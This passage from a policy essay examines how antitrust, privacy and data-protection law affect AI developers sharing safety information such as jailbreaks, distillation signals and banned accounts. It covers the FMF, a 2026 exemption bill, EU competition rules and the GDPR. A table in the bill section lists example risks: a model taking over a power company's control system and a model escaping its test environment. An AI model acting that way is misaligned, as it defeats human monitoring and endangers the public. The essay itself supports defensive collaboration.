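Another option is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and can limit a winning plaintiff to actual rather than triple damages. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. Just Security's article is more sceptical, because the Act suits formal contracts better than quick contact between researchers. The FMF might be able to use it, since its members already have a written agreement.

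### How caution affected the work on distillation

Meserole, the FMF's director, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed countering it at all. The distinction makes some legal sense, because explaining how to recognise a distiller resembles the technical exchange that the DOJ approved for TruSTAR, while deciding together which customers to cut off could resemble a boycott.

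The FMF's members may have been more cautious than the law required. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and OpenAI's view is that its safety talks need no waiver. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold data and can use antitrust law as an excuse. But a company's lawyer would have reason to be cautious even if most exchanges were legal, because the lawyer may get much of the blame for a lawsuit and suffers little when a warning arrives late.

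Small companies may be even more cautious. According to Just Security's article, a start-up has fewer lawyers to spare for this kind of review. It also isn't covered by the FMF's agreement, so it would have to assess each exchange from scratch.

### The proposed exemption

A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would give developers much more certainty. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored it with a bipartisan group in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk. The examples in the second column don't come from the bill.

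| Covered risk | Information that might qualify |
|---|---|
| Theft, distillation or weaponisation by a hostile state, or an entity it owns, controls or directs, that seriously threatens national security | Network addresses behind a state-directed distillation campaign |
| Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen |
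| Disruption of critical infrastructure with serious effects on security or public health | A test in which a model took over a power company's control system |
| A substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down AI | An account of how a model escaped from its test environment |
| AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | Evidence that a model can run AI research without help |
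| Vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile state | A flaw that exposes a model's weights |

The hostile states are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The bill's list covers most of what the FMF's agreement covers but leaves out much everyday misuse. A developer that warned its rivals about a romance scammer would get no protection from the bill and would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, as it does now.

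Even distillation might not be a simple case, because Moonshot AI and MiniMax are private companies and a defendant might have to show that the Chinese state owned, controlled or directed them. The bill defines a risk as the "potential" for harm, so a developer probably wouldn't need to identify the person behind every account before sharing a warning. The bill's separate category for unauthorised access, which includes systematic querying to copy a model, could also help. But developers would have to connect the activity to one of the listed dangers, and much of it looks like ordinary office work.

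The exemption would be an affirmative defence. If someone sued, the developers would have to prove it more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows an insubstantial part of their conduct to have other purposes, but a plaintiff could still point out that stopping distillation protects a developer's profits as well as national security. Because proving the defence requires evidence, a developer might win only after an expensive lawsuit.

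The sponsors included several safeguards:

- A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.
- The protection for sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.
- The DOJ can seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove their defence, or if it shows that their conduct would probably increase the overall risk.
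- Private lawsuits remain possible over anything the exemption doesn't cover.

The bill's list of banned exchanges doesn't include release dates, although they can be as sensitive as prices. A developer could share a release date if it could prove that security was the only substantial reason. The bill also bans boycotts, and a joint decision to cut off a reseller might count as one. Another clause, which covers agreements to limit the "use" of AI, might allow such a decision, but only if the developers first notified the DOJ in writing.

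The bill requires notice only for a joint delay or limitation, not for ordinary sharing, so an engineer could send a jailbreak to a competitor without telling the government. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes the duty more broadly, saying that companies must give notice before "any coordinated action".

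Supporters listed in the summary include Google, the Software & Information Industry Association, the campaign group Encode AI and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share security warnings. The Law Reform Institute also supports the bill and advised its sponsors on it. Just Security's article is by people who developed an earlier proposal through the institute, so its claim that abuse would be "highly unlikely" is an advocate's view, although the safeguards give it some support.

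The sponsors had already tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Bob Latta's June version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), required companies to notify the FTC as well as the DOJ before a joint delay, and removed the exemption if either agency determined that the companies weren't acting in good faith. Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment on 13 July (*Congressional Record*, 2026). Both amendments protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay. The separate bill goes much further by protecting the agreement to delay itself.

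Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. There seems to be no public confirmation that the final text will include the exemption. The separate House bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2026) showed no further action by late August, and the bill doesn't seem to have advanced since.

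### Sharing data is different from agreeing to slow down

Much of the opposition to an exemption concerns a different kind of cooperation, in which developers agree to delay or limit their most advanced models. Such an agreement would restrict output, which courts may treat as illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety would be a weak defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, engineers defended a professional rule against bidding on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Developers that exchange jailbreaks don't need to make that argument, because they can keep competing as hard as before.

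In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, and said the agreement could harm the companies' paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The lawsuit could discourage developers from pooling jailbreaks or incident data, even though it isn't about such pooling. Plaintiffs often use contacts between competitors as evidence of a secret agreement, and a record of regular safety calls would show that the companies had opportunities to make one. Developers could protect themselves by keeping staff who decide on prices and launches out of those calls, and by recording what participants shared.

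On 15 September Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration in October called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shut out competitors. That criticism also concerned a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

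The worry is reasonable, because a slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead, especially if it also bound smaller rivals. But the worry is a weak objection to sharing a jailbreak. Sharing one takes nothing away from a company outside the group unless the members also use the information to keep that company out. Ferguson's 2024 dissent suggests he might accept guidance on data sharing even if he opposed an exemption for slowdowns.

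Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI companies but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because it is easier to amend than a law. The Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the experts might have been more willing to support an exemption for sharing technical warnings.

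Guidance would protect developers less than an exemption would, because the DOJ and the FTC can say what they themselves will challenge but can't stop customers, competitors or state officials from suing. The 2014 cybersecurity statement had the same limitation, and Congress didn't pass an exemption until 20 months later.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can authorise companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law, so they don't have to wait for Congress. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has held that federal antitrust law doesn't apply to restraints on competition that a state imposes as a matter of policy. This exemption covers private companies only if the state clearly declares its intention to displace competition and actively supervises what the companies do.

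Active supervision of a daily exchange could be difficult. State officials would need real power to review and reject the companies' decisions, and staff who understood jailbreaks well enough to do so. They could more easily supervise one set of rules for the exchange and inspect samples of what passed through it. A state could act sooner than Congress, but its approval wouldn't protect the companies from other countries' competition laws.

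Congress could also pass the July bill's clause on data sharing without its clause on joint delays. That would leave out the coordinated early access for government testers that some supporters want, but it would remove the part of the bill that has drawn most of the criticism.

### Competition rules in the European Union

Most leading developers sell their models in Europe, where a US exemption wouldn't apply. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" (knowing cooperation between competitors without an agreement) that restrict competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for violations.

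The Commission's 2023 guidelines list future prices, production plans and intentions among the most sensitive information competitors can share. The Commission can treat some exchanges of this kind as harmful by their nature, without proving that prices rose or quality fell. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement. It also presumed that companies that stay in the market take account of what they hear. A developer that receives a rival's release date without asking for it should therefore object clearly and keep a record of the objection.

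Old, aggregated or public data is usually safer to share. The Commission sets no fixed age at which information becomes harmless, because prices in some markets change every day and in others every few years. As in the US, using an intermediary doesn't make an exchange legal, but the guidelines recommend precautions such as having an independent trustee process the data or confining it to a "clean team" whose members don't work on commercial decisions.

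Developers can also defend an exchange that restricts competition, but they must show that it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. A jailbreak exchange should rarely need this defence, but an exchange of capability scores might. The developers would then have to explain why a simple warning that a model had crossed a danger threshold wouldn't have been enough.

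### Passing on users' data

An antitrust exemption wouldn't give developers permission to share their users' data. The 2015 Act authorises companies to share qualifying threat information despite any other law, but it requires them to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The July bill includes neither the authorisation nor the requirement.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications may disclose. These companies generally can't disclose the content of messages to anyone without consent or another exception. They may give a customer's name, email address or payment details to a private company, but they need legal process or an exception to give the same details to a government agency. Under the act, a developer could therefore send a list of banned accounts to a competitor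 more easily than to a government hub.

Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, and it's unclear how far it applies to them. Unlike an email, which the provider carries to another person, a prompt goes to the developer's own system. A developer could argue that it is the recipient and may therefore consent to disclosure. That argument would be weaker for a company that only hosts another developer's model.

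If the Act does apply, even a fingerprint could count as content, because the legal definition includes information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". A SHA-256 hash reveals almost nothing about a prompt to someone who can't guess its wording, but BinaryShield's fingerprints preserve meaning, so a court might treat them more like a summary. A note that a user had asked for instructions to make a nerve agent would almost certainly reveal content.

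One exception lets a provider disclose content when necessary to protect its own rights or property. Anthropic could rely on it to share distillation prompts with another developer in order to trace a campaign against Claude. The exception would be harder to use for warning OpenAI about an attack that threatened only OpenAI. Developers could instead ask users for consent in their terms of service, but a vague sentence about security partners might not convince a court that users had agreed to give their private conversations to a competitor.

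In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not distinguish between content and account records, because both can be personal data. A developer needs a legal basis for sharing either, most likely a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person. Fraud prevention counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation. The developer must also share only what is necessary, keep the data accurate and delete it when it is no longer needed. A permanent, unexplained blacklist would break several of these rules.

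A list of suspected criminals faces a further obstacle under the GDPR, which allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or when a law with suitable safeguards permits it. Whether a suspicion counts as such data can depend on how specific it is. An entry labelled "unusual volume of requests" is less likely to fall under the rule than one labelled "payment card fraud", though the second would be more useful to the recipient.

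The GDPR can also cover hashed email addresses. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that can't realistically identify anyone from it. That could help developers that use private set intersection, because neither side can read the other's unmatched entries. But each side recognises the matches from its own records, so those are personal data for both. The company that supplied the list still knows who is on it, so it has to follow the GDPR for every entry.

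People generally have a right to be told, usually within a month, when a company obtains their data from someone else. A developer may delay or withhold that notice if it would seriously undermine the purpose of obtaining the data, as it might if it helped a fraudster escape. Withholding it would be much harder to justify once an investigation had cleared the customer.

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied this rule to a German credit agency that only calculated scores, because lenders relied heavily on them. By the same reasoning, a shared warning system could be responsible for bans if its members automatically banned anyone it flagged. Losing a chatbot subscription may not be serious enough for the rule to apply, but losing access to a model that a person's business depends on could be.
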